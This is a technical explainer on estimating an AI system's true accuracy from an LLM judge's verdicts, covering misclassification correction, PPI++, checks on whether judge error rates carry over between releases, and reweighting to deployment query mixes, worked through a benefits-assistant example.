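The benefits evaluator's corrected score of 85.6% has a standard error of 2.5 points. With a random calibration set it would have been 2.8 points, because such a set would contain fewer wrong answers than hers. But 300 random human labels, without any judge, would have given a standard error of 2.0 points. Even if the judge marked an unlimited number of test answers, the corrected score's standard error would fall only to about 2.2 points, because the judge's two error rates would still be uncertain.

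A different split of the calibration set wouldn't help much. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the best division of a fixed number of labels:

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{correct answers}} \approx \left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-\text{specificity}}{1-\text{sensitivity}}}$$

For the benefits judge this gives about 95 wrong answers and 205 correct ones, almost exactly what she has. (The rule assumes error rates close to zero, but the full variance formula gives nearly the same split.)

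Lee and colleagues also work out when the corrected judge score beats the same number of random human labels. For a large random calibration set and unlimited test answers, it does so if

$$\theta(1-\theta) \;\ge\; \frac{(1-\theta)\,t(1-t) + \theta\, s(1-s)}{J^2}$$

where $s$ is sensitivity and $t$ specificity, as before. The left side is the variance of a single human label, and the right side is the corresponding variance after the correction. For the benefits assistant the two sides are 0.123 and 0.183, so the judge loses. A specificity of 0.70 instead of 0.60 would have been just enough.

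The condition is equivalent to $\rho^2 \geq 1/2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the human and judge marks. The benefits judge's $\rho^2$ is 0.40. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.854 for there to be any true accuracy at which using the judge is better than using human labels alone. When both are 0.90, using the judge is better if true accuracy is between 17% and 83%. When both are 0.95, the range is 6% to 94%. A very accurate system needs an especially good judge, because human labels alone already give a fairly precise average when nearly all the answers are correct.

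Lee and colleagues checked seven judges (three Claude models, three GPT-4.1 models and Gemini 3 Flash) on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving the model Alpaca-13B. None met the condition at any win rate, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of human preferences, they tested four judges for estimating GPT-4's win rate, and one, GPT-4.1-mini, met the condition. It had failed on Chatbot Arena, so the task matters as well as the judge. Newer judges may do better. However, users' votes are partly a matter of taste, which probably limits how well any judge can predict them, while benefits questions have more definite answers.

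But the condition compares human labels only with the misclassification correction. It would be a mistake to conclude that a judge that fails it is useless. With random labels, the large-sample variance of PPI++, EIF and unconstrained maximum likelihood is

$$\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{m}\left(1 - \frac{n}{n+m}\,\rho^2\right)$$

as Shen and colleagues show. The first factor is the variance of the human average, so any correlation at all between the judge and the humans reduces it. For the benefits judge, the expression in brackets is 0.65. The evaluator would need about 460 random human labels to match what 300 labels and the judge achieve together. With a weaker judge the saving could be tiny: a $\rho^2$ of 0.04 would save about ten labels. In small samples, the error in estimating $\lambda$ could cancel such a small gain.

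If the evaluator had planned to score only one release, she would have done better to mark 300 random answers and use PPI++. Her enriched calibration set makes more sense if she expects to score several batches of answers. An average of human marks describes only the batch it came from, but the misclassification correction lets her reuse the same 300 marks for each batch, even if the share of correct answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

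### Which method to use

| Situation | Method |
|---|---|
| The judge has scored every test answer, but people have marked none | Mark random answers within bins of judge score and take the weighted human average |
| People have marked a random sample of test answers | PPI++, or EIF if the judge gives scores; report the human average beside it |
| As above, but the judge's J is near zero | Human average |
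| People have marked few random answers, and limits on the judge's error rates are well founded | PPI++, with constrained maximum likelihood as a second estimate |
| The calibration set has extra wrong answers, and the selection rates are known | Weight each mark, then proceed as for a random sample |
| The calibration set has extra wrong answers, and the selection rates are unknown | Misclassification correction, if the judge's error rates carry over to the test |
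| As above, but J is near zero or the error rates don't carry over | Mark a new random sample |

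## Checking that the judge's error rates still apply

The benefits evaluator can reuse the error rates from her 300 marked answers only if the judge is as likely to accept a correct answer, and as likely to reject a wrong one, in the new batch as in those 300. The share of correct answers can differ between the two sets.

This is a strong assumption, because "wrong" covers very different mistakes. If the assistant gives the wrong number of leave days, the judge can compare the number with the plan document. If the assistant quotes the right clause on dental cover abroad but overlooks another clause that overrides it, the judge may miss the mistake. The judge's specificity will be lower on a batch with more mistakes of the second kind, even though the judge hasn't changed.

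### Error rates by query type

In the constructed calibration set, the judge's specificity was 0.45 on exceptions and 0.70 on the other query types. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 6 to 44 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The example gives a single sensitivity, 0.97, and we will assume that it holds for every query type. For exceptions, the corrected accuracy is then

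$$\frac{0.70 + 0.45 - 1}{0.97 + 0.45 - 1} = \frac{0.15}{0.42} = 0.357$$

| Query type | Judge accepts | Corrected with pooled specificity (0.60) | Corrected with each type's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine look-ups | 94% | 94.7% | 95.5% |
| Calculations | 80% | 70.2% | 74.6% |
| Exceptions | 70% | 52.6% | 35.7% |
| All, in the test's mix | 88.8% | 85.6% | 85.4% |

The assistant seems to get just over half of the exceptions right when the correction uses the pooled rates, but barely more than a third when it uses the judge's specificity on the exceptions themselves. The total hardly changes, so an evaluator who looked only at that would miss the problem.

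The total is stable only because exceptions happen to account for similar shares of the wrong answers in the calibration set (40%) and the test (about 44%, or 129 of 293, by the corrected figures). The judge's overall specificity on the test is therefore about 0.59, close to the pooled 0.60. The pooled rate would be further off in a batch with more exceptions, such as the queries the assistant will receive in use.

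The 35.7% is also rough, because the specificity on exceptions was estimated from only 40 answers. If that specificity were 0.35 or 0.55, both of which are plausible, the corrected accuracy would be 16% or 48%, respectively. The assumption of equal sensitivity matters most for routine look-ups, because nearly all of those answers are correct. If the judge accepted 95% of correct look-ups instead of 97%, the corrected accuracy on look-ups would be 98.5%.

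### Why the error is divided by J

Let $s$ and $t$ be the judge's true sensitivity and specificity on a batch of answers, and let $s'$ and $t'$ be the rates that the evaluator borrows from elsewhere, with $J' = s' + t' - 1$. If the batch's true accuracy is $\theta$, the judge accepts on average

$$p = \theta s + (1-\theta)(1-t)$$

If the borrowed rates were right, it would instead accept

$$p' = \theta s' + (1-\theta)(1-t')$$

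The correction turns $p'$ into exactly $\theta$. Each extra point in the acceptance rate adds $1/J'$ points to the corrected accuracy, so the correction turns $p$ into $\theta + (p-p')/J'$. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the error in the corrected accuracy:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\theta\,(s-s') - (1-\theta)(t-t')}{J'}$$

For exceptions, the pooled specificity is too high by 0.15. The resulting error is 0.643 × 0.15 / 0.57, or 17 percentage points, which is the gap between 35.7% and 52.6%. Fiedler derives the same formula for two models that share one calibration set.

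The formula also applies to a new release. Suppose release 5 of the assistant is no more accurate than release 4, but its wrong answers are more fluent, so the judge's specificity falls from 0.60 to 0.45. The headline score rises from 88.8% to 91.0%. If both scores are corrected with release 4's error rates, the corrected accuracy rises from 85.6% to 89.4%. Both increases come entirely from the change in the judge's specificity, and the correction enlarges the false gain from 2.2 to 3.8 percentage points.

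The correction is more useful when two releases differ a lot in accuracy, because it restores a difference that the raw scores understate. If the releases are close in accuracy, the raw scores understate the difference only slightly, so the correction's division mostly magnifies any change in the judge's error rates.

### Borrowing one model's error rates for another

Fiedler's case study, from May 2026, shows how large the error can get. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered 1,290 mathematics questions and 717 biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer letter and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler used the benchmark's answer key, not human markers, to determine which answers were correct. A random third of the questions were used for calibration and the rest for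 testing. Fiedler treated Qwen as the existing model, whose answers had already been marked, and Gemma 3 as a new model with no marked answers.

In biology, Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. It rejected 40% of Qwen's wrong answers and 35% of Gemma 3's. Its J was therefore 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma 3. The other judge had a J of 0.53 for Qwen and 0.18 for Gemma 3. Both judges accepted the same share of Gemma 3's correct answers (74.6%), which suggests that something in those answers lowered J. Perhaps Gemma 3 often wrote too little reasoning to support the letter it chose.

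Gemma 3 was the more accurate model in biology, with 76.6% against Qwen's 71.8%. The table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw scores | Qwen's error rates for both | Each model's own error rates | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
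| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |

The wrong model already led on the raw biology scores, and correcting both scores with Qwen's rates roughly doubled or tripled its apparent lead. When Mistral Large's verdicts were corrected this way, Gemma 3's accuracy came out at 24.4%, 52 points too low. The formula above explains about 46 of those points, and the rest is presumably due to noise in the estimated rates.

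Using each model's own rates removed the confident wrong answer, but in biology it left intervals about 100 points wide. PPI++ got the direction right with the same number of labels as the borrowed correction, because it divided them between the two models, but its estimate of Gemma 3's lead in biology was about three times too large. Fiedler attributes this to the poor judges. An unlucky split could also have contributed, since every estimate used the same random third of the questions for calibration.

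PPI++ does not reduce the number of labels needed here. Fiedler shows that when an evaluator has labels for only one model, PPI++ is unbiased for the other only if $\lambda = 1/J$, which makes it identical to the misclassification correction. In Fiedler's simulations, the model with labels had a J of 0.3. When the other model's J was 0.6, correcting both models with the same error rates produced more bias than using the raw scores, and the intervals missed the true difference more often.

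### New versions of the same system

Fiedler's two models came from different developers, so successive versions of one system might be more alike. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, September 2026) tested this on coding agents, which are language models that work through a programming task in steps. Li took 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. All 35 used the same simple agent program, mostly with different models, and they included 20 pairs of successive versions chosen before the judging began. For each of 250 issues, three judges read the issue and each agent's proposed code change (its patch), then decided whether the patch solved the issue. The software's own tests supplied the reference result.

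The judges' error rates varied greatly from agent to agent. The error in the last two columns is the average distance, in percentage points, between the estimated and actual difference within a pair of versions.

| Judge | Share of failed patches accepted: median (range) | Error, raw scores | Error, previous version's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% (7.5% to 95.0%) | 3.3 | 20.3 |
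| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% (9.5% to 90.0%) | 2.9 | 21.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% (2.0% to 69.0%) | 5.1 | 16.5 |

Across all three judges, reusing the previous version's rates raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of 60 comparisons worse. In about a third of the comparisons, the corrected accuracy fell below zero or above 100%, so Li set it to the nearest limit. The judges' median J on these pairs was only 0.19 to 0.38, so the correction multiplied every mismatch in the error rates by roughly three to five.

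The correction also magnifies sampling noise, so some of the extra error would have appeared even if the judges' error rates had been stable. Li therefore simulated judges whose errors depended only on the issue and on whether the patch worked. The correction made the average error 1.7 times as large for the simulated judges and 5.2 times as large for the real ones, so most of the increase came from error rates that differed between versions.

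The judges' raw scores were also unreliable. For one change to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tests showed a difference in success rate of −0.4 points, with an interval from −5.2 to +4.4. The raw scores showed a gain of 8.0 points with GPT-5 mini as the judge and 9.6 points with GPT-6 Sol, and both intervals excluded zero.

The judges tended to accept a larger share of the failed patches from stronger agents. On the same issues, they accepted failed patches from the better half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than from the weaker half. The pattern recurred in eight configurations of another agent program, OpenHands, but these were tested on the same 250 issues. If the same is true of answers about benefits, the judge's specificity will fall as the assistant improves, and scores corrected with old error rates will exaggerate each improvement.

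Test results don't always show whether a patch solves the issue. When GPT-5.5 reviewed 175 failed patches that most of the judges had accepted, it disagreed with the test result on 41. Adjusting for such disputes lowered the average false acceptance rate by only two to four points and barely weakened its link with the agents' ability. Li had also prepared a review by two people, but neither had yet supplied any labels. Human labels were available only in Li's smaller analysis of 1,106 web-agent attempts, which experts had marked. In that analysis, using the judge's error rates from another agent raised the average error from 4.3 to 6.7 points.

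In a third dataset, two customer-service agents handled the same retail tasks. GPT-4o's success rate was 9.0 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's when measured by whether the database ended up in the correct state, but 17.8 points higher when judged by GPT-6 Sol. The policy barred agents from using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn, but Claude did this about seven times in a typical successful conversation. GPT-6 Sol was instructed to check that the agent followed the policy, and it cited this rule in about a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations. That was arguably right, but it was a different standard from the database check. The benefits evaluator could have the same problem if a new release stopped citing sources and the judge's instructions penalised answers without a citation, while the specialists didn't mind.

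Many teams rerun the judge from time to time on a fixed set of marked answers. Li also points out that this can show that the judge has changed, for instance after an update by its supplier, but not that it does worse on answers from a new release of the AI system, because the set contains none of them.

### When a sample shows no difference

A judge's error rates for one group may not be safe to use for another, even when a test finds no statistically significant difference between the groups' rates. In Fiedler's mathematics results, the 95% intervals for the difference in J between the two models included zero for both judges. Applying Qwen's error rates to the other model still made Qwen appear clearly ahead, when the two models were practically level.

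Comparing J alone can also hide a difference, because different pairs of rates can give the same J. Fiedler repeated the study with engineering questions. Mistral Large rejected 80% of Qwen's wrong answers but 64% of Gemma 3's, and it accepted 65% of Qwen's correct answers and 71% of Gemma 3's. These differences partly offset each other, so the interval for the difference in J included zero, although the interval for the difference in specificity clearly did not. Correcting with Qwen's rates made Gemma 3 appear to lead by 20.8 points when its true lead was 1.2. The evaluator should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

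A test on a small sample can easily find no significant difference between a judge's error rates, even when they do differ. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about 180 invented cities, films and scientists under six prompt conditions, some of which pressed the model to answer as if the thing existed. An automatic scorer flagged responses that made unsupported claims. On 288 responses, the scorer's overall F1 against a separate language model's labels was 0.916, but it wrongly flagged 1 of 38 acceptable responses under one prompt and 7 of 21 under another.

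A test for equal rates across the six prompts gave a p-value of 0.105, but the audit was too small for this result to show that the rates are equal. Crayton calculates that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take about 292 acceptable responses per prompt, and the audit had between 20 and 38.

Crayton then had the separate model label 300 matched cases under each of four follow-up prompts, two of which weren't among the original six. The automatic scorer found 9.3 points more unsupported claims when the prompt expressed certainty than when it was neutral. With the reference labels, the difference was 2.3 points, and its interval included zero. The scorer had overstated the effect by 7.0 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 12.8. Two other comparisons had the same direction with both sets of labels. None of the labels came from people, so these figures measure disagreement between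 automatic systems, but the same calculation would work with human labels.

The benefits evaluator has 40 wrong answers on exceptions and 60 on other types. Suppose the judge's true specificity were 0.55 on exceptions and 0.65 on the other types. A test at the usual 5% level would detect the difference only about 17% of the time, yet using 0.65 for exceptions would inflate their corrected accuracy by roughly 8 points. If she observed a difference of just 2 points, its 95% interval would run from about −18 to +22 points.

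To show that the rates are close enough, she would have to set the largest tolerable difference in advance and then find that an interval for the difference lies entirely within that limit. The error on exceptions would be sure to stay below 3 points only if the two specificities agreed within about 2.7 points. Even if the observed rates were identical, she would need roughly 2,600 wrong answers in each group to establish that level of agreement. She could instead mark about 1,000 random exceptions, which would give their accuracy to within 3 points without relying on the judge.

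### Testing the corrected figure on fresh human marks

A more practical approach is to test the corrected accuracy itself. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, do this with what they call a transport test. Their judge gives each response a score. Using a small set of expensive labels from one system's responses, they fit a function $f$ that predicts the label from the score. They then obtain labels for a small sample of responses from each new system and calculate

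$$\text{average of } \big(\text{label} - f(\text{judge's score})\big)$$

For a random sample, the expected value of this average is the new system's true average label minus the average that $f$ predicts for it. If $f$ is still right on average for the new system, this average should differ from zero only because of sampling error. If it clearly differs from zero, they either refit $f$ with labels from the new system or withhold the estimate of the system's average quality.

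They tried this on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts with five systems. The function fitted on the base system passed the check on a near copy of that system, a premium model and a version with a different prompt. It failed on a system set up to be unhelpful, where it overstated the average score by 0.31. Where a system passes, this kind of calibration seems to work well. With labels for 5% of the responses, the method ranked 99% of system pairs correctly, and it averaged 94% across all the settings they tried. Intervals from the raw judge scores contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions, while the best corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

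These results are encouraging but come from a fairly easy test. The expensive labels came from GPT-5 rather than people, so the experiment shows that one language model's scores can predict another's. A deliberately unhelpful system is also far easier to detect than a new release whose wrong answers have become slightly more convincing.

The benefits evaluator can apply the test to her accept-or-reject judge. With the pooled error rates, she would expect 72.9% of the accepted exceptions and 5.3% of the rejected ones to be correct. In a random sample of 100 exceptions, of which the judge accepts 70, that comes to about 53 correct answers. Suppose the specialists find 36. The average residual is −17 points with a standard error of about 4.4, so the pooled rates clearly fail on exceptions. (This treats the two expected percentages as exact. A full calculation would include their uncertainty.)

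With 20 exceptions instead of 100, the standard error would be about 10 points, and the same 17-point shortfall wouldn't be significant at the 5% level. A transport test that finds nothing wrong is therefore less reassuring when its confidence interval is wide.

She also has to run the test within each query type. If she ran it on all query types together, the expected residual would be only −0.2 points, because the errors on different types nearly cancel. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that the mean residual can be zero despite such errors, and they suggest also checking the residuals within ten bands.

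Looking for a warning sign that needs few or no new human marks would take less work. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (September 2026), Afrin and Shihab examined one candidate, the difference in the tested system's accuracy between the old and new kinds of question. They used 13 judges that gave a probability that each answer was correct. For each judge, they fitted a rule for adjusting these probabilities in one subject area and applied it in another, making 1,176 transfers across eight areas in total. This kind of calibration differs from sensitivity and specificity, but it raises the same question of whether it carries over.

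The accuracy gap only weakly predicted how well the adjustment transferred. In the main set of transfers the correlation was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. The paper also derives a formal test that rejects a borrowed adjustment when the gap is too large for chance to explain. The test rejected no adjustments in the real data. In simulations with 1,024 labels per area, it rejected 13% of the adjustments that were off by more than the allowed amount, so an adjustment that passes may still be off by that much.

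Afrin and Shihab found it more useful to spend 16 labels from the new area on fitting a new adjustment. Compared with using a borrowed adjustment, this cut the share of transfers in which the probabilities got worse from 13% to 9% with one adjustment method and from 34% to 12% with another. Their headline comparison of 34% with 9% mixes the two methods. The exact sizes of these reductions are uncertain because each area had only 40 questions and most of the correctness labels came from fixed rules.

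They also prove that no procedure can guarantee good calibration in a new area without labels from that area or a further assumption. In the benefits example, a 70% acceptance rate on exceptions fits an accuracy of 52.6% if the judge's specificity is 0.60 and 35.7% if it is 0.45. The acceptance rate is the same in both cases, so only the specialists' marks can show which accuracy is right.

### What to check, in order

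1. Calculate sensitivity, specificity and J for each query type and each model or release, with intervals. For the benefits judge, J is 0.42 on exceptions (0.26 to 0.58) and 0.67 on the other types (0.55 to 0.79), if sensitivity is equal. A J near zero in any group rules out the correction for that group. The evaluator should also check the assumption of equal sensitivity by counting the accepted and rejected correct answers of each type.

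2. Draw a fresh random sample from the answers that the accuracy claim covers, have specialists mark it, and run the transport test within each type. For a comparison of two releases, Li recommends marking both releases' answers to the same randomly chosen queries, and treats 40 queries as a rough minimum. PPI++ can then combine these marks with the judge's verdicts. In Li's coding data it made the intervals only about 5% narrower than the marks alone at 80 tasks, so most of the information came from the marks. A new release calls for a new sample, as do the audits that continue after launch.

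3. If the rates differ or the test fails, estimate separate rates for the affected group, provided there are enough marked answers. Crayton's attempt at this shows how quickly the precision goes. With 48 calibration responses per prompt, the corrected difference between two prompts was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. If the fresh sample is random and reasonably large, its plain average or PPI++ will usually be a better choice than a new misclassification correction.

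4. If there aren't enough marks for any of these, make a weaker claim. The evaluator could report that the judge accepted 70% of the answers on exceptions and that their true accuracy is unknown, while still giving a corrected figure for routine look-ups. Fiedler warns against trying several estimators and reporting whichever gives the most favourable result. For exceptions, that would mean choosing the pooled rates and reporting 52.6%.

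## Reweighting to the deployment queries

The corrected accuracy of 85.4% describes the benefits test, where 70% of the questions are routine look-ups, compared with only 40% of employees' queries. To estimate accuracy on employees' queries, the evaluator averages the corrected accuracies of the three query types again, this time weighting each type by its share of those queries. Survey statisticians call this post-stratification because the weights are applied after sampling.

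### The reweighted accuracy

Let $w_k$ be the deployment share of query type $k$ and $\theta_k$ its corrected accuracy. Then

$$\theta_{\text{deployment}} = \sum_k w_k\,\theta_k$$

With separate error rates for exceptions and for the other types, the constructed example gives

$$0.40 \times 0.9552 + 0.35 \times 0.7463 + 0.25 \times 0.3571 = 0.733$$

| | Deployment share | Corrected with pooled error rates | Corrected with separate error rates |
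|---|---|---|---|
| Routine look-ups | 40% | 94.7% | 95.5% |
| Calculations | 35% | 70.2% | 74.6% |
| Exceptions | 25% | 52.6% | 35.7% |
| All, in the test's mix | | 85.6% | 85.4% |
| All, in the deployment mix | | **75.6%** | **73.3%** |

Choosing between pooled and separate error rates for the judge changes the accuracy estimate by 2.3 points in the deployment mix, because exceptions make up a quarter of the queries. The choice hardly mattered in the test's mix, which had fewer exceptions. The 73.3% from separate rates is the better estimate, since the judge was clearly more lenient on exceptions.

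Together, the two corrections lower the headline score of 88.8% by 15.5 points, much more than the sum of their separate effects. Correcting for judge error alone gives 85.4%, a drop of 3.4 points, and reweighting the raw acceptance rates alone gives 83.1%, a drop of 5.7. The raw rates understate how much worse the assistant is at exceptions. The judge accepts 94% of look-ups and 70% of exceptions, a gap of 24 points, but the gap in corrected accuracy is 60 points. Shifting weight from look-ups to exceptions therefore lowers the score more after the judge correction. An evaluator who follows Gans's advice to weight domain scores by usage, but uses a judge's uncorrected scores, will usually understate the effect of the query mix.

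Once the evaluator has the accuracy for each query type, she can calculate the overall accuracy for other mixes in a minute. If the number of exception queries doubled while the others stayed the same, the shares would become 32%, 28% and 40%, and overall accuracy would fall to 65.7%.

### Which step comes first

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on every query type, the evaluator can do the two steps in either order. Let $p_k$ be the share of type $k$ that the judge accepts, and $t$ the common specificity. The deployment shares add up to one, so

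$$\sum_k w_k\,\frac{p_k + t - 1}{J} = \frac{\left(\sum_k w_k\,p_k\right) + t - 1}{J}$$

On the left she corrects each type's acceptance rate and then averages, while on the right she averages the acceptance rates and then corrects once. With the pooled rates, the right-hand side is (0.831 + 0.60 − 1)/0.57, which is again 75.6%.

If the judge's error rates differ between query types, she has to correct each type's score before reweighting. Suppose she reweights first and gets an acceptance rate of 83.1%. She now needs one specificity for the whole mix, and might average the specificities using the deployment shares. That gives 0.64 and a corrected accuracy of 77.1%, which is further from 73.3% than the pooled figure was. The average is wrong because specificity concerns only wrong answers, which are not split between types in the same proportions as queries. Exceptions are 25% of the queries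 but about 60% of the wrong answers. Weighting by wrong answers gives a specificity of 0.55 and a corrected accuracy of 73.3%. But she can only work out how the wrong answers are split by correcting each type separately, and then she no longer needs the single correction.

### What has to hold within each type

Post-stratification changes how much each query type counts but keeps the accuracy measured on the test for that type. The 73.3% is therefore right only if the assistant is as accurate on employees' queries of each type (look-ups, calculations and exceptions) as it was on the test's.

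Reweighting by label can fail when the mix of easy and hard queries under a label differs between the test and deployment. Suppose that 120 of the 200 exceptions in the test involve one policy and 80 involve several, such as parental leave during a posting abroad. The judge accepts 75% of the answers in the first group and 62.5% in the second, which makes 70% overall, as before. Correcting for the judge's error rates on exceptions gives accuracies of 47.6% and 17.9%. Now suppose that 100 of the 125 exceptions in the deployment log involve several policies. Accuracy on exceptions in deployment would be 23.8% instead of 35.7%, and overall accuracy would be 70.3% instead of 73.3%, even though the reweighting used the correct share of exceptions.

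Changing the wording of a question can have a similar effect, even when its content stays the same. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite benchmark questions in the styles of 1,200 invented characters, checked that each version still contained the information needed to answer, and gave the questions to ten open-weight models. On CosmosQA, a test of common-sense reading, Qwen-3-32b's accuracy was 78% with the best-scoring styles and 73% with the worst. On a set of data-science programming tasks, it was 18% and 12%. The worst-scoring styles used simpler sentences and more hedging. Nobody knows how closely these styles match real people's writing, and the gaps are probably somewhat exaggerated because the researchers picked the best and worst styles by their scores. But employees' messages to a chatbot are unlikely to read like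 test questions, just as the students' questions in Kucia and Gawlik's study didn't read like the generated ones. If wording lowers the benefits assistant's accuracy by five points on every type of query, its overall accuracy will be five points lower whatever the weights.

The test can also be too hard. Teams often add questions that an earlier release got wrong, and these stay in the test under the same labels as ordinary questions.

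The specialists' fresh marks for the transport test can reveal either problem if the answers they mark are to logged queries. If the specialists pass 60 of 100 calculations when the test implied 74.6%, the test's calculations are too easy and the evaluator should use the new marks for that type. She could also replace the whole test with logged queries, which would make reweighting unnecessary, but somebody would have to write an official answer for each one before the judge could mark it.

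### Coarse or fine types

Dividing exceptions into single-policy and multi-policy ones would have removed the three-point error. A division helps when the smaller types differ in accuracy and also make up different proportions of the test and the log. With two subtypes, the error from leaving a type whole is

$$\text{error} = w \times (\text{difference in accuracy}) \times (\text{difference in share})$$

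where $w$ is the deployment share of the whole type and the last factor compares a subtype's share of that type in the test and in the log. Here that is 0.25 × 29.8 × 0.40, or 3.0 points. If the multi-policy exceptions had made up 40% of both, or if the assistant had handled both kinds equally well, dividing them would have changed nothing except the random error.

The random error grows quickly as types get smaller. If the evaluator divided the 200 exceptions into ten subtypes of 20, each acceptance rate would have a standard error of about 10 points before any correction. The log has only 125 exceptions, so the evaluator would estimate each subtype's deployment share from about a dozen queries. The calibration set has 40 wrong answers on exceptions, so the evaluator would estimate the judge's specificity on each subtype from about four.

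The evaluator can use different types for the two steps, though. If the judge's error rates are the same for every subtype of exception, she can do the steps in either order. She can therefore reweight the acceptance rates by fine subtype and then correct the result with the error rates for exceptions as a whole. In the example, the reweighted acceptance rate on exceptions is 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 62.5% = 65%, which the correction turns into 23.8%. But she can't easily verify that the judge is equally lenient on both subtypes when she has perhaps 20 wrong answers of each.

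Types can be levels of difficulty instead of topics. When Truong and colleagues checked the rewritten questions, they discarded different questions for different characters. To make the scores comparable, they sorted the original questions into ten groups by how well the models had done on them and reweighted the groups to restore the original balance. The benefits evaluator can't copy this directly, because nobody has marked any answers to the logged queries. She needs signs of difficulty visible in the query itself, such as the number of policies it involves or whether it depends on an earlier turn.

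### Weights for individual queries

Some differences don't come in types. Length varies continuously, and so do embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents a text's meaning. Importance weighting extends post-stratification to such descriptions by giving each test question its own weight. For a question with description $x$, the weight is the density ratio

$$r(x) = \frac{\text{how common } x \text{ is among deployment queries}}{\text{how common } x \text{ is among test questions}}$$

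and the weighted accuracy is

$$\frac{\sum_i r(x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i r(x_i)}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If $x$ is just the query type, the weights are 0.40/0.70 = 0.57 for look-ups, 1.75 for calculations and 2.5 for exceptions, and the result is the same as post-stratification.

With longer descriptions, the evaluator has to estimate the ratio. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of doing so. Kernel density estimation fits a smooth density to each set and divides one by the other. A nearest-neighbour method compares an item's average distance to its closest neighbours in each set. Logistic regression predicts which set an item came from, and the odds it assigns to the deployment set are proportional to the ratio.

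To apply the logistic method to the benefits example, the evaluator pools the 2,000 test questions with the 500 logged queries. Among the exceptions, 200 are from the test and 125 from the log, so the odds that an exception is from the log are 0.625. The test is four times as large as the log, so the evaluator multiplies these odds by four and gets a weight of 2.5, the same as before.

The judge's errors still need correcting. If the error rates differ between types, the evaluator can put the correction inside the average by replacing each verdict $v$ (1 for accept, 0 for reject) with

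$$\frac{v + \text{specificity} - 1}{J}$$

using the rates for that type. On exceptions, an accepted answer then counts as 1.07 and a rejected one as −1.31. These values mean nothing for a single answer, but over the 200 exceptions they average 35.7%, and she can combine them with any weights she likes.

### Large weights

A few questions with large weights can strongly affect the average. Suppose that ten of the 2,000 test questions are long messages with several parts, and that such messages make up 10% of the log. Each of the ten gets a weight of 20, so changing the verdict on one of them moves the weighted acceptance rate by one percentage point.

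The effective sample size summarises the loss of precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i r_i\right)^2}{\sum_i r_i^2}$$

It is the number of equally weighted answers that would give about the same precision. For the three query types the weights sum to 2,000 and their squares to about 2,932, so

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2{,}000^2}{2{,}932} \approx 1{,}364$$

Reweighting the benefits test to the deployment mix is therefore like losing about a third of its 2,000 answers. The formula uses only the weights, so it doesn't account for verdicts being less predictable on some query types than on others. Verdicts on exceptions vary more than verdicts on look-ups and also have the largest weights. The standard error of the reweighted acceptance rate is 1.1 points, about the same as from 1,160 random deployment queries. With the ten long messages, $n_{\text{eff}}$ would be about 711.

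A common remedy is clipping, which sets every weight above some limit to that limit. If the evaluator clips at 5, the effective sample size in the long-message example rises from 711 to about 1,822, but the long messages count for 2.7% of the average instead of 10%. If the assistant is right on 30% of long messages and 75% of the rest, its true accuracy is 70.5% and the clipped estimate would average 73.8%. Clipping reduces random error but adds bias, which raises the score here because the messages that lost weight were the hard ones. The evaluator should report the estimate with and without clipping. If the two differ much, she needs more long messages in the test.

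The same problem arises when human marks and judge verdicts go into one weighted estimate. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, extend the idea behind PPI++ to a deployment mix. Their estimator has the same form but uses weighted averages throughout. For $m$ human marks covering a fraction $\pi$ of the test, the large-sample variance is

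$$\frac{\text{average of } r^2\,(y-\theta)^2}{m}\,\Big(1-(1-\pi)R^2\Big)$$

where $\theta$ is accuracy in deployment and $R^2$ measures how much of the weighted variation in human marks the judge's signals explain. The weights enter as squares. With 300 random human marks on the benefits test and no help from the judge, this gives a standard error of about 3.5 points. Exceptions, a tenth of the answers, account for 63% of the variance. Had the specialists marked 300 answers to random logged queries instead, the standard error would be 2.6 points. Averaging within each query type before applying the shares would bring the 3.5 down to about 3.0, because the accidental mix of types in the sample would no longer matter.

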